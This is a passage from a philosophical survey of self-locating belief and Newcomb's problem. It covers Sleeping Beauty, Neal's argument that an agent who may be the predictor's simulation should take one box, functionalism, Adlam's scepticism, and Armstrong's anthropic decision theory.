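The objection more relevant to the agent is that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to assign each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for assigning a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson, following John Maynard Keynes, thinks that this kind of uncertainty calls for a range of probabilities rather than a single number. On this view, the symmetry between Al and his duplicate shows only that the hypothesis that he is Al and the hypothesis that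 he is the duplicate deserve the same range, which could be 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1.

Weatherson illustrates how a coin toss could become uncertain in this way. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows his method but knows nothing about horses. She then hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. Before the party, she could say there was a one in six chance that the die had landed on two. Now she knows that it landed on two if and only if horse two won, and she has no idea how likely that was. In the coma case, Al similarly learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson adds that Al will have particular stray thoughts when he wakes and can't be sure that an original and a duplicate are equally likely to have them.

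This seems a good reply to Elga's argument, and it explains why lacking a reason to change one's credence doesn't give one a reason to keep it. But it doesn't restore Dr. Evil's confidence, because an agent who must treat the two hypotheses alike can't be certain of one of them, whether or not she can assign them probabilities.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the agent doesn't know how many copies there are. Among the cases so far, this was true only of the one with the die. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all of this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

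Halfing keeps the prior odds between possible worlds, then divides each world's probability among its wakings. Thirding weights each world by its number of wakings, so with a fair coin every possible waking gets the same probability.

| Rule | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
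| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

David Lewis defended halfing by arguing that Beauty learns nothing new when she wakes, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake whatever happened. Elga defended thirding, and one of his reasons concerns the last column. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking. A halfer like Lewis who learns that it is Monday would then be two-thirds confident that an untossed fair coin will land heads. Double halfers answer 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday, but they have to give up the ordinary rule for updating on new information.

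Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, also supports thirding with a bet. At each waking, Beauty can take a bet that wins her $2 if the coin landed tails and loses her $3 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she wins $4 over the two wakings on tails and loses $3 on heads, an average gain of 50 cents per experiment. A thirder values each bet at about 33 cents and accepts. A halfer who looks at one bet at a time expects to lose 50 cents and declines. She could justify accepting by treating her decision now as settling what she does at both wakings, and so counting the tails winnings twice, but that assumes a view about how her choices are linked.

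In his main argument for thirding, Beauty should consider everything she is experiencing, down to each itch and passing thought, and ask how likely it is that somebody would have exactly these experiences. Any one waking is very unlikely to produce them. Tails gives her two wakings instead of one, which makes it almost twice as likely that one of them will, and this favours tails by two to one. She doesn't have to ask which waking is the present one.

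This depends on the two wakings differing in small ways. If Tuesday exactly repeated Monday, it would not provide a second chance of producing these experiences, and the same calculation would give heads a probability of 1/2. An exact simulation is such a repeat, so the more accurate the predictor's simulation is, the less Neal's method supports thirding. The method also does not address which experiences are one's own, so Nora can't use it to work out how likely she is to be the copy.

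If the predictor always runs one simulation, Nora's credence that she is the simulation should be 1/2 under both halfing and thirding. Cooper and colleagues' predictor simulates her only if a fair coin lands tails. For this predictor, her credence should be 1/4 under halfing, which is half the probability of tails, and 1/3 under thirding.

### Whether the simulation has experiences

All of these calculations assume that Nora could be the simulation. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* makes this assumption explicit. Neal writes that an accurate simulation will create another conscious being "if you accept a functionalist view of consciousness", and that you then have no way of knowing that you are not that being. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, such as responding to inputs and producing other states and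 behaviour, and not by what they are made of. On this view, a program that did everything Nora's brain does would have whatever experiences she has.

John Searle argued that a computer running a program for answering questions in Chinese wouldn't understand Chinese, because a person who didn't know the language could carry out the same program by shuffling symbols according to rules, without understanding any of it. Neal thinks that the person and the room together embody another entity which does understand. One objection is that the person could memorise the whole program and still not understand Chinese. Neal replies that such a person would need to be at least a billion times faster than any human, so our ordinary sense of what goes on in people's heads is no guide. This reply may weaken Searle's intuition, but it doesn't establish that the program has experiences, even if we grant that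 it understands.

Suppose that the simulation has no experiences. Nora might then reason, "I am having experiences, the simulation has none, so I am the original." The argument is valid, and Elga's principle doesn't rule it out, because the principle covers individuals in subjectively indistinguishable states, and a process without experiences isn't in a subjective state. If the simulation outputs the sentence "I am having experiences", that gives her no more reason to doubt her conclusion than a recording of the same words would.

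An exact simulation of Nora would go through the same steps as she does, so both would output the claim that they are the original because they have experiences, and one of them would be wrong. Nora can reply that they use different methods, since she starts from an experience and the simulation doesn't. But something in her brain makes her say that she has experiences, and its counterpart in the simulation produces the same words without any experience. Her experience seems to have made no difference to what she said, so it is hard to see how her saying it could be good evidence.

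Nora's defender can respond in two ways. The defender can say that she knows her experiences directly, rather than by noticing what she is inclined to say about them, and accept that experiences play no essential part in causing people to talk about them. Alternatively, the defender can say that experiences affect behaviour in a way no unconscious program could reproduce. In that case the simulation isn't an exact copy, and it might diverge from Nora just when she starts thinking about her own experience, which would make it a worse predictor.

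The first way out seems coherent, so Nora may be able to know that she is the original if functionalism is false. But she would need to be confident that it is false, and few people are entitled to that confidence. If she is unsure, the truth of functionalism has the same role as the coin toss in Beauty's case. Suppose she gives functionalism a probability of 20%, and assumes that the simulation has experiences if and only if functionalism is true. Halfing gives her a credence of 10% in being the simulation. Thirding gives her about 17%, and raises her credence in functionalism to a third. If the predictor ran a thousand simulations, thirding would make her more than 99% confident in functionalism. Nick Bostrom raised a similar problem with a presumptuous philosopher, who is a trillion times more confident in one cosmological theory than in another because the first implies a trillion times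 as many intelligent species. Neal doesn't think that Bostrom's case refutes thirding, but it is difficult to accept that Nora could learn so much about the mind from the number of simulations.

Even if Nora can know which she is, she can't use the knowledge to choose differently from an exact simulation. If she concludes that she is the original and takes both boxes, the simulation will have output the same conclusion and choice. In a discussion of Newcomb's problem on the website Constructor Theory, the player is an automaton. The simulated automaton must assume that the boxes could still be empty and that its own choice will determine what goes into them. The original automaton reasons the same way and reaches the same conclusion. Neither automaton needs to have experiences for this argument to work, but one that does have them must not treat them as proof that it is the original.

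### Doubts about the question

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that there is no credence Nora ought to have. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's place in the world. Someone who wakes without an alarm may wonder what time it is. Her uncertainty is really about what the world is like, because she wakes only once that morning and her biology determines when. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating. He may know everything about the world, including that it contains Dr. Evil and Dup, and still wonder which of them he is. No physical process placed him in one body rather than the other, so his credence can't reflect how such a process works.

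People often defend equal credences by pointing out that copies who bet according to them will win the most money in total. Adlam asks why an agent should want to maximise the total. In an example she adapts from David Albert, researchers make five copies of a sleeping woman, destroy the original body and label the copies 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They keep the copies asleep for a year and feed each in proportion to her number. When the copies wake, each must bet on what her number is before finding out how heavy she is. They should all bet on 1 if they want as many copies as possible to win, but on 10 if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass. Adlam concludes that in practice a purely self-locating credence just encodes how much the agent cares about each copy, and that nobody is rationally required to care about copies equally.

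She doesn't think the aim of believing truths helps either, because one would have to specify whose true beliefs count. She also doesn't accept indifference as a basic principle of reason, since its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In Nora's case, for example, the predictor's computer might carry out every step on two processors as a safeguard. Nora's credence that she is simulated would then be 1/2 if she counts programs and 2/3 if she counts processors.

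Adlam's betting argument is hard to apply to Nora, however, because it assumes that the copies all adopt the same strategy, since nothing distinguishes them. Anyone who accepts this assumption can compare strategies without any self-locating credence, because if both runs end in one-boxing, the original gets the million. A causal decision theorist doesn't accept it, because she wants to know what this particular choice will cause. That depends on whether she is in the computer or in the room, even if she cares only about the money that the original takes home. Her credence about where she is therefore concerns what her choice affects, and how much she cares about each run doesn't settle it. If Adlam is nevertheless right that reason places no constraint on this credence, the causal theorist lacks the guidance she needs to evaluate her choice.

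A more radical view is that until the copies' observations differ, there is no fact about which of them is "me". On this view, one state of mind is realised in two places, and the word "I" in its thoughts doesn't refer to the copy in either place. If one copy then sees green walls and the other sees white ones, there are two states of mind, each with a definite location. With an exact copy in Newcomb's problem, the observations could differ only after the choice, so while Nora deliberates, it would be neither true nor false that she is the simulation.

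This would explain why reflection never settles the matter, but O'Leary's case makes it hard to believe. When he wakes in the trunk at 1:00, his state of mind is the same as it will be at 2:00, so he can't tell which time it is, but his thought "it is now 1:00" is still true. In the same way, each thought about being the simulation occurs either in the computer or in Nora's head, and seems to be true in one and false in the other. Lewis's account of shared stages doesn't help the radical view, because the sharing ends at the scan. A defender could insist that the state of mind is what thinks, and that the places where it is realised don't think separately. But then there is only one thinker at the moment of choice, and she has to decide knowing that her decision occurs in both places.

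## The argument that you should take one box because you may be the simulation

If the copy and the original are two thinkers, and neither can tell which she is, then Nora has a reason to take one box that doesn't depend on evidential decision theory. If she is the copy, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet and will fill it according to what she does. A causal decision theorist has to take this possibility into account, so two-boxing no longer dominates.

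### How the argument goes

Several people found the argument independently. In a footnote to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal recalls writing a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He adds that Aaronson described it in a blog post in November 2005, and that a blogger called Count Iblis did the same a month later. Lewis came close to it in 1979 with his example of the replica. Neal finds it strange that such examples appeared in the literature without anyone noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

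In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson thinks that anyone who can reliably predict what Nora does with the boxes must have a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of her. Nora could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters, so the predictor would need access to every memory she might use. Aaronson therefore calls the problem "you-complete", a joke based on complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class.

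The argument has four premises:

1. The predictor forecasts Nora's choice by running a simulation of her, and the simulation is a thinker too.
2. While she deliberates, Nora can't tell whether she is the original or the simulated copy.
3. If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.
4. Whichever she is, she wants the original to end up with more money.

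The conclusion is that Nora should take one box even under CDT, unless she thinks she is extremely unlikely to be the copy. The fourth premise is debatable because the copy will never spend the money, but it holds at least if Nora planned all along to give the money to charity, as Neal suggests.

The argument also weakens a well-known defence of two-boxing. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box. He isn't allowed to speak, but Nora knows he would tell her to take both boxes whether he sees a million dollars or nothing. Neal replies that if Nora is a simulation, the friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise one box. The claim about his advice is doubtful. A friend who knows he is in the real room also knows that nothing can change the contents of the box, so he should still want Nora to take both. He would advise one box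 only if the predictor had simulated him too and he couldn't tell whether he was the real friend or the simulated one. But Neal doesn't need this claim, because advice meant for someone in the real room is no use to Nora unless she knows she is there.

### The sums

Neal sets out four possibilities. The amounts in the table are what the original takes home.

| Where Nora is, and what the other run does | If she takes one box | If she takes both | Gain from one-boxing |
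|---|---|---|---|
| Original; the copy took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Original; the copy took both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Copy; the original will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Copy; the original will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If Nora thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the copy, the expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This gain is the same whatever the other run does, so it doesn't depend on how faithful the simulation is.

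An evidential theorist also takes one box, but she calculates the gain as $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. With a very good predictor, that is about twice the causal theorist's figure. Neal explains that the causal theorist counts only the effect of one run's choice. Two runs make the choice, and if both take one box, the total gain is 2 × $499,500.

More generally, let s be Nora's credence that she is the copy. One-boxing gains s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000, which is positive whenever s is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. Most disputes about self-locating belief therefore make no difference to her decision. With Cooper and colleagues' coin-tossing predictor, one-boxing gains $249,250 at the halfer's credence of 1/4 and about $332,667 at the thirder's 1/3. If she thinks functionalism is only 20% likely, and that if it is true she is equally likely to be the copy or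 the original, her credence is 10% and the gain is still $99,100. A range of credences from 0.2 to 0.8, of the kind Weatherson recommends, is also entirely above the threshold, though a range from 0 to 1 is not. Someone who agrees with Adlam that reason places no constraint on this credence can't use the threshold at all.

The threshold is low only because the transparent box holds so little compared with the million. If it held $400,000, the threshold would be about 29%. With the coin-tossing predictor, causal theorists who are halvers would then take both boxes, while those who are thirders would take only one.

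Mistakes can also happen after the simulation has finished. Neal mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. Suppose the assistant does the opposite of what he should 10% of the time, at random. The copy then raises the chance of a million from 10% to 90% by choosing one box, which is worth $800,000. If you give equal credence to being the copy and being the original, the gain from one-boxing falls to $399,500. It reaches zero when the assistant is right 50.05% of the time. EDT switches between one box and two at the same accuracy, so the two theories never disagree for a predictor of this kind.

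### A predictor that runs no simulation

An obvious objection to the first premise is that Newcomb's problem only needs a predictor that is right often enough for one-boxers to do better than two-boxers, and people predict one another fairly well without copying anybody. Neal accepts this and works out in detail how someone could build a predictor with present-day technology.

His predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, their height and their brain size. Suppose that 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in one where 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a person's category, it is right about 89% of two-boxers but only 73% of one-boxers. To be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, it has to randomise. If it forecasts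 one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it is right about 77% of each.

Finding out how people choose requires some deceit, since what they say about a hypothetical million may not match what they would do. The predictor tells a sample of people that they face a real predictor with a certain accuracy, perhaps bribing others to pose as past participants, and then observes the sample's choices. If those choices wouldn't allow it to reach the accuracy it claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

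A little experimental evidence suggests that this could work. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the same session, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, and the stakes were around a dollar, so we can't infer much about how people would behave with a million dollars at stake. But Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people.

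Nora must also believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to her, whichever option she takes. She won't believe this if she knows her category and what the predictor forecasts for it, because she then learns nothing more about the box from her choice. She can believe it if she doesn't know her category, and she plausibly wouldn't know it if the predictor uses gene variants or brain volume. Neal concedes that private knowledge is the biggest threat to this belief. While deliberating, Nora might think of an argument for two-boxing so unusual that she doubts a predictor who knows only her category could have allowed for it. Neal claims only that we can easily imagine a case in which nothing like this happens.

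### Why Neal would take both boxes from it

When the predictor uses categories, nobody runs a copy of Nora, so she can be sure she is the original. CDT then favours taking both boxes. Neal thinks this is correct, and tries to persuade one-boxers by starting from a case where nearly everyone agrees with CDT.

In the smoking lesion case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Susan enjoys smoking, and nearly everyone thinks that she should smoke. Evidential decision theorists can agree, because her desire already tells her that she probably has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it. Neal changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Susan's desire is then no longer evidence that she has the lesion. Neal thinks that she should still smoke, although evidential decision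 theory now seems to imply that she shouldn't.

His next case is what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto, who know that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box, but not which. The predictor knows which, and fills everybody's opaque box if one-boxers are the majority. A typical Torontonian who takes one box has reason to think that most others would too, and so that her box is probably full. EDT therefore favours one box. But if anybody finds $1 million, everybody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and one-boxers can't use the argument "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" here.

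In the original problem, one-boxers can point to their higher average winnings. When the predictor is right 77% of the time, they average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000. But within each of the two categories of people, two-boxers get $1,000 more. In the smaller category every opaque box is full, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,001,000. In the larger one the averages are $139,000 and $140,000. One-boxers are richer overall only because more of them belong to the category whose opaque boxes are all full, and nobody can join that category by taking one box. This seems to me a better argument than the comparison with smoking, since it uses the same people and boxes as the one-boxers' own argument.

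It won't persuade a committed evidential theorist. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher whose work Neal discusses at length, argues that it matters that Nora doesn't know her category. Her choice is a symptom of what is in the box only until she learns what links it to the forecast. Ahmed sees nothing wrong with taking one box before she learns this and both afterwards, and says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. Neal finds it clearly irrational to pay for information when you will do the same thing whatever it turns out to be, as an evidential theorist apparently would in the revised smoking case. The same disagreement divided people over Newcomb's problem, but here it doesn't involve a mysterious predictor.

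### Near-perfect prediction

Sorting people into categories can make a predictor only so accurate. The more details about Nora's brain it uses, the fewer past participants resemble her, and eventually it can use the details only by knowing how brains work. Neal therefore thinks an accuracy like 0.9999 requires simulating her thoughts. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer for both kinds of predictor, which is that Nora should take both boxes if the predictor is moderately good and one box if it is nearly perfect. So he thinks the widespread intuition in favour of one-boxing with a nearly perfect predictor is no evidence against CDT, which gives the same answer.

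One might reply that a predictor would hardly ever be wrong if it invited only philosophers who have defended the same answer in print for decades. But these philosophers would know what they had published, so they could work out what was in the box before choosing, like the graduate student whose predictor asked only about her degree.

A larger difficulty is that Neal assumes functionalism. If it is false, Nora may be able to know that she isn't the simulation. Neal says in a footnote that she should then treat the predictor as if it used categories, but he doesn't argue for this. She would have to take both boxes even when the predictor is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, which is where two-boxing is hardest to accept. So anyone who rejects functionalism still faces the old dispute over whether to take one box or both. Neal also grants that some simulations may be too detailed to resemble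 categories but too crude to be conscious, and says that we don't understand consciousness well enough to know whether there are any.

He also sets aside the possibility that Nora merely suspects the predictor of simulating her. This matters because even a small chance of a simulation can favor one-boxing. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor runs one conscious simulation, and a 99% chance that it uses categories. If she halves, her credence in being the copy is 0.5%, and one-boxing still gains $4,005. A causal theorist should take both boxes only if she thinks the chance of a simulation is below about 0.2%. That is easy to believe with today's technology, but she does need to believe it, and not just that the predictor is more likely to use categories.

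If the agent is a program, the predictor could run an exact duplicate in the same artificial surroundings on a faster computer. Neal warns that the right decision for an AI may not be the right one for a human, because the AI's case raises questions that don't come up with people. One is whether a program and its duplicate, running on two computers, are two conscious beings or one. If there are two, the earlier calculation applies and one-boxing gains $499,500. If there is one, its decision presumably determines both whether the opaque box is filled and which boxes the original takes, so one-boxing gains $999,000. In either case, a program that reasons causally and wants the original to have the money should take one box, so it can decide without answering that question.

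### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't simulate Nora perfectly might run several simulations, with different random events in each, and predict the choice that most of them make. Neal works through a case with three simulations, assuming that Nora can randomise her choice and that she and her three copies all take one box with the same probability p. At least two copies take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The original therefore expects $1,000,000 times that probability, plus $1,000 × (1 − p) from the transparent box.

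The best value of p is about 0.99983, so Nora should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. A single two-boxer among the copies doesn't change the majority, so a small chance of two-boxing occasionally gains the original $1,000 with almost no risk of losing the million. On average, this strategy earns eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal admits that the gain is underwhelming, but it is enough for his case against treating the original and the copies as one person.

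Nora can reach the same answer by reasoning from her uncertainty about whether she is the original or a copy. Her credence that she is the original is 1/4, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is a copy, her choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore $1,500,000 × p(1 − p) − $250. At p = 0.99983 this is zero, so she is willing to randomise. The gain would be negative if she were more likely to one-box and positive if she were slightly less likely to, so either change would give her a reason to return to this probability.

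However, the same formula creates a problem for the causal theorist. Suppose Nora is sure that the other three runs will take both boxes, so that p = 0. No copy can then change the majority by itself, and one-boxing loses $250 on average, so she takes both boxes. The copies reason in the same way, and the original gets $1,000. Causal reasoning can lead her to one-box only if she thinks that each of the others has at least a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking one box. That probability is low, but with a single simulation she didn't need to believe anything about the other run. An evidential theorist avoids this problem because she treats her own inclination to one-box as evidence about the others.

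### Does uncertainty about identity rescue causal decision theory?

Opponents of CDT can accept the calculations so far and still say that the argument rescues the theory in only one example. Suppose two identical deterministic programs run in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. They must do the same thing, so each ends up with $1,000,000 if they send the money and $1,000 if they don't. Even if a program doesn't know which of the two it is, under CDT it should keep the $1,000, because doing so causes it to be $1,000 richer whichever one it is. Nora's uncertainty helped her for two reasons that don't apply to the programs. She might have been the simulation, whose choice determined whether the box was filled, and both the simulation and the real Nora wanted the same person to have the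 money.

A causal theorist can accept this result, as Neal does for two human embezzlers in a similar dilemma. He attributes our discomfort to a moral intuition against the assumption that the embezzlers don't care about each other at all. But he relies partly on the claim that each embezzler resembles the other no more than she resembles any embezzler of the same type, which isn't true of exact duplicates. For duplicates, the causal theorist must either accept giving up a million or deny that a program could care about itself and be indifferent to its duplicate. I find the example hard to dismiss, and it suggests that uncertainty about identity isn't a complete defence of CDT.

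Another objection is that Nora might know which run she is in, for instance because the simulated room has green walls and the real one has white. Under CDT she will then take both boxes when she sees white, as in the original problem, but here she does well by it. The copy sees green, realises that its choice determines what goes into the box, and takes one. The original then takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. The predictor has made a mistake, and can avoid repeating it only by painting both rooms the same colour or lying about the paint, so that Nora can no longer use the walls to work out which run she is in. The objection therefore fails if the predictor uses a simulation. It succeeds if the predictor uses some other method, but causal theorists already recommended taking both boxes in that case.

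Another objection is that the method of prediction shouldn't matter so much. Suppose two predictors are each right 77% of the time. One uses categories, and the other runs a faithful simulation but has an assistant who fills the boxes wrongly 23% of the time. One-boxers average the same winnings with either predictor, and so do two-boxers. Yet under CDT, Nora should take both boxes from the first predictor and only one from the second, where one-boxing has an expected gain of $269,500 over two-boxing. This looks arbitrary to an evidential theorist, because the odds are identical. The causal theorist can reply that the averages describe how people who make each choice fare, while Nora wants to know what her own choice will cause. Her choice can affect what is in the box only with the second predictor, because there she may be the simulation.

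The last objection concerns the figures that a causal theorist compares. Suppose Nora thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and starts out 99% sure that the other run will take both boxes. One-boxing is then worth $505,495 to her and two-boxing $5,995. The difference is still $499,500, so she makes the right choice. But she also knows that the simulation is nearly perfect, and that if she takes one box the original will almost certainly get about $1,000,000. It seems odd to choose by a figure that she wouldn't expect to be right once she had chosen. A causal theorist can reply that only the difference between the options matters. That is a sufficient answer with a single simulation, but with three, the size of the difference depends on what Nora expects the other runs to do, and a false expectation can cost her the million.

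### Is this still Newcomb's problem?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Nora doesn't know this if she may be the simulation. Neal acknowledges that one could therefore say she isn't facing Newcomb's problem. In that case, he would conclude that Newcomb's problem is impossible with a nearly perfect predictor, and CDT still wouldn't have given a wrong answer.

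Considered from outside, the original is in the situation Nozick described, sitting in front of a box whose contents nobody can change. But a decision problem also depends on what the agent believes her options might bring about, and Nora has to consider four possibilities where the standard table has two. A causal theorist should therefore probably say that Nora's decision problem differs from Newcomb's, even though the original is in Newcomb's situation. On this view, the argument shows that someone who met an extraordinarily good predictor couldn't be sure she was facing Newcomb's problem, not that CDT favours one-boxing in it.

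This may be enough for a causal theorist who wants to explain why one-boxing seems so sensible when the predictor is nearly perfect. But many one-boxers think Nora should leave the $1,000 behind even if she is certain that she is the original and that the predictor has finished its work. In that case, the possibility of being the simulation gives her no reason to do so.

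## What the simulated agent is trying to bring about

The argument for one-boxing assumes that the copy would want the original to have the million. That is easy to believe if Nora means to give the money to charity. But most people who imagine facing the boxes imagine spending the money themselves, and it isn't obvious why a copy who wants to do the same should care how much Nora gets.

### Two ways of wanting a million dollars

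An indexical preference is about what happens to "me" rather than to anyone who fits a description. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries. Nora and an exact copy of her can differ in the same way. If both want "as much pleasure for me as possible", each wants a different person to benefit, even though they think the same thoughts. They would want the same outcome if both wanted the original to have as much money as possible.

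Suppose Nora is selfish in this way and gives equal credence to being the original and being the copy. If she is the original, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the copy, she gets nothing either way. One-boxing therefore costs her $500 on average. If she wanted the original to have the money, it would instead gain $499,500 on average. So the selfish Nora takes both boxes, and the copy does the same because it reasons as she does. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and Nora gets $1,000.

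However, this result requires the copy to be almost completely indifferent to the original. Suppose that Nora, if she is the copy, values a dollar for the original w times as much as a dollar for herself. One-boxing then gains 0.5 × w × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, which is positive whenever w is above 0.001. The copy shares Nora's friends, plans and affections, so it would be surprising if it cared about her less than a thousandth as much as about itself. If the transparent box held $400,000 instead of $1,000, w would have to exceed 0.4, and ordinary selfishness might well be enough to make her take both boxes.

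*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post by a mathematics student who found the one-boxing argument independently, admits that the assumption about the copy's interests may be a "failure point". The student argues in its defence that anyone designing an agent would want it to work for its real counterpart. That may be true, but it gives a selfish agent no reason to become the kind of agent a designer would want to build. Neal, commenting on the post, recommends treating the original and the simulation as two people making two decisions. He compares Nora to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. The comparison makes her uncertainty less mysterious, but it makes the assumption look more demanding, because two people don't usually have the same interests.

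Cooper and colleagues assume in their model that every run of the agent evaluates its options with the same utility function, wherever the run occurs in the sequence of events. That function assigns a number to each final outcome. A preference for "my" pleasure would need a function that also depended on who was evaluating.

### A copy that wants the money for someone else

A predictor could deliberately give the two runs different interests. Nora wants money for her charity. Suppose the predictor edits the copy so that it wants money for a museum instead, and seems to remember always having wanted this. Removing the copy's interest in money would ruin the forecast, but this edit changes only which cause it wants to fund. The predictor tells both runs that one of them supports a charity and the other a museum, and that the winnings will go to the original's cause. It doesn't tell them which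 one is the original.

Nora can now reason that if she is the original, taking both boxes gets her charity an extra $1,000. If she is the copy, the original supports the museum, so filling the opaque box would only help the museum. Under CDT she should therefore take both boxes. The copy reasons the same way about its museum, so the predictor correctly forecasts two-boxing, and the charity gets $1,000.

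This is harder for the causal theorist than the case with the green walls, where Nora could tell that she was the original and profited from a bad forecast. Now she can't tell which run she is in, and the simulation predicts her perfectly, but causal reasoning still loses her the million. An evidential theorist takes one box, because her choice is as good evidence about the copy's choice as it was before the edit.

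In an online discussion of this trick, one participant replied that the agent knows only that the predictor is always right, so she may as well think of it as a perfect simulator. This reply doesn't help a causal theorist who knows about the edit. If she doesn't know about it, she can still give some credence to being an unedited copy, and a credence of about 0.1% is enough to justify taking one box.

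### What a selfish agent counts as herself

Selfishness can also mean different things to agents who have copies. Armstrong shows this with a version of Sleeping Beauty in which a machine creates one woman if a fair coin lands heads and two women in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each woman can pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong assumes that identical women make identical decisions, so either everyone buys or nobody does.

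| What each woman cares about | Expected gain if everyone buys | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| The total for all the women created | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | £2/3 |
| The average for the women created | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |
| Herself, identified by her body | ½(1 − x) − ¼x | £2/3 |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |

To explain the selfish cases, Armstrong calls the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them is created, with equal probability. A Beauty who identifies herself by her body doesn't mind if Snow White is created alone and wastes money on a coupon, so she counts the loss on heads only half the time. A Beauty who identifies herself by her psychology regards whoever is created on heads as herself, so she always counts the loss. On tails, both kinds of Beauty care about only one of the two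 women.

The prices are those we would expect from a thirder and a halfer, but Armstrong never assigns a probability to being one woman or the other. This fits Adlam's view that an apparent self-locating credence may really be a measure of how much an agent cares about each copy. Armstrong relies on the women's decisions being linked, which a causal theorist can reject. He anticipates this objection for selfish agents and suggests that they could think of the link as a deal that each would want all the others to accept.

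### A thousand copies

In the coupon case, a coin determines how many copies there are, but in *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, an online puzzle by a writer called pallas, the agent's own choice does. Suppose Nora sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates a thousand simulated copies of her. Each copy faces what seems to be the same computer, but its buttons don't create anybody. Nora and her copies each care only about their own payoff, and since they are all identical, they all press the same button.

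| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Whether Nora is the original or a copy, she gets 0.1 more by pressing "sim". But if everyone presses it, 1,001 agents get a total of 201 (1 + 1,000 × 0.2), an average of about 0.20. If the original presses "not sim", there are no copies, and the only agent gets 0.9.

Under CDT, Nora should press "sim". If she is the original, she gets 1 instead of 0.9. If she is a copy, the original has already pressed "sim", and pressing "not sim" won't turn her into the original. An evidential theorist who divides her credence equally among the agents she might be should press "not sim". Given that she presses "sim", she has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original and can expect about 0.20. Given that she presses "not sim", she must be the original and gets 0.9.

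Suppose an original knows that she is the original, perhaps because a light glows on the real computer and on none of the simulated ones. She should then press "sim" on either theory, because she learns nothing further about who she is from her choice, and pressing "sim" gets her 1 rather than 0.9.

Several participants in the discussion compared the puzzle with Newcomb's problem, because in both, one option is better whoever you are but has a worse expected payoff. But the usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers are richer, is ambiguous here. Agents who press "not sim" are richer on average than agents who press "sim", but the reverse is true of originals. One participant suspected Simpson's paradox, in which every group does better under one option but the overall average is worse, because the option also changes the sizes of the groups. That seems to be what is happening here, since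 pressing "sim" lowers the average by adding a thousand badly paid agents, without taking anything from the original.

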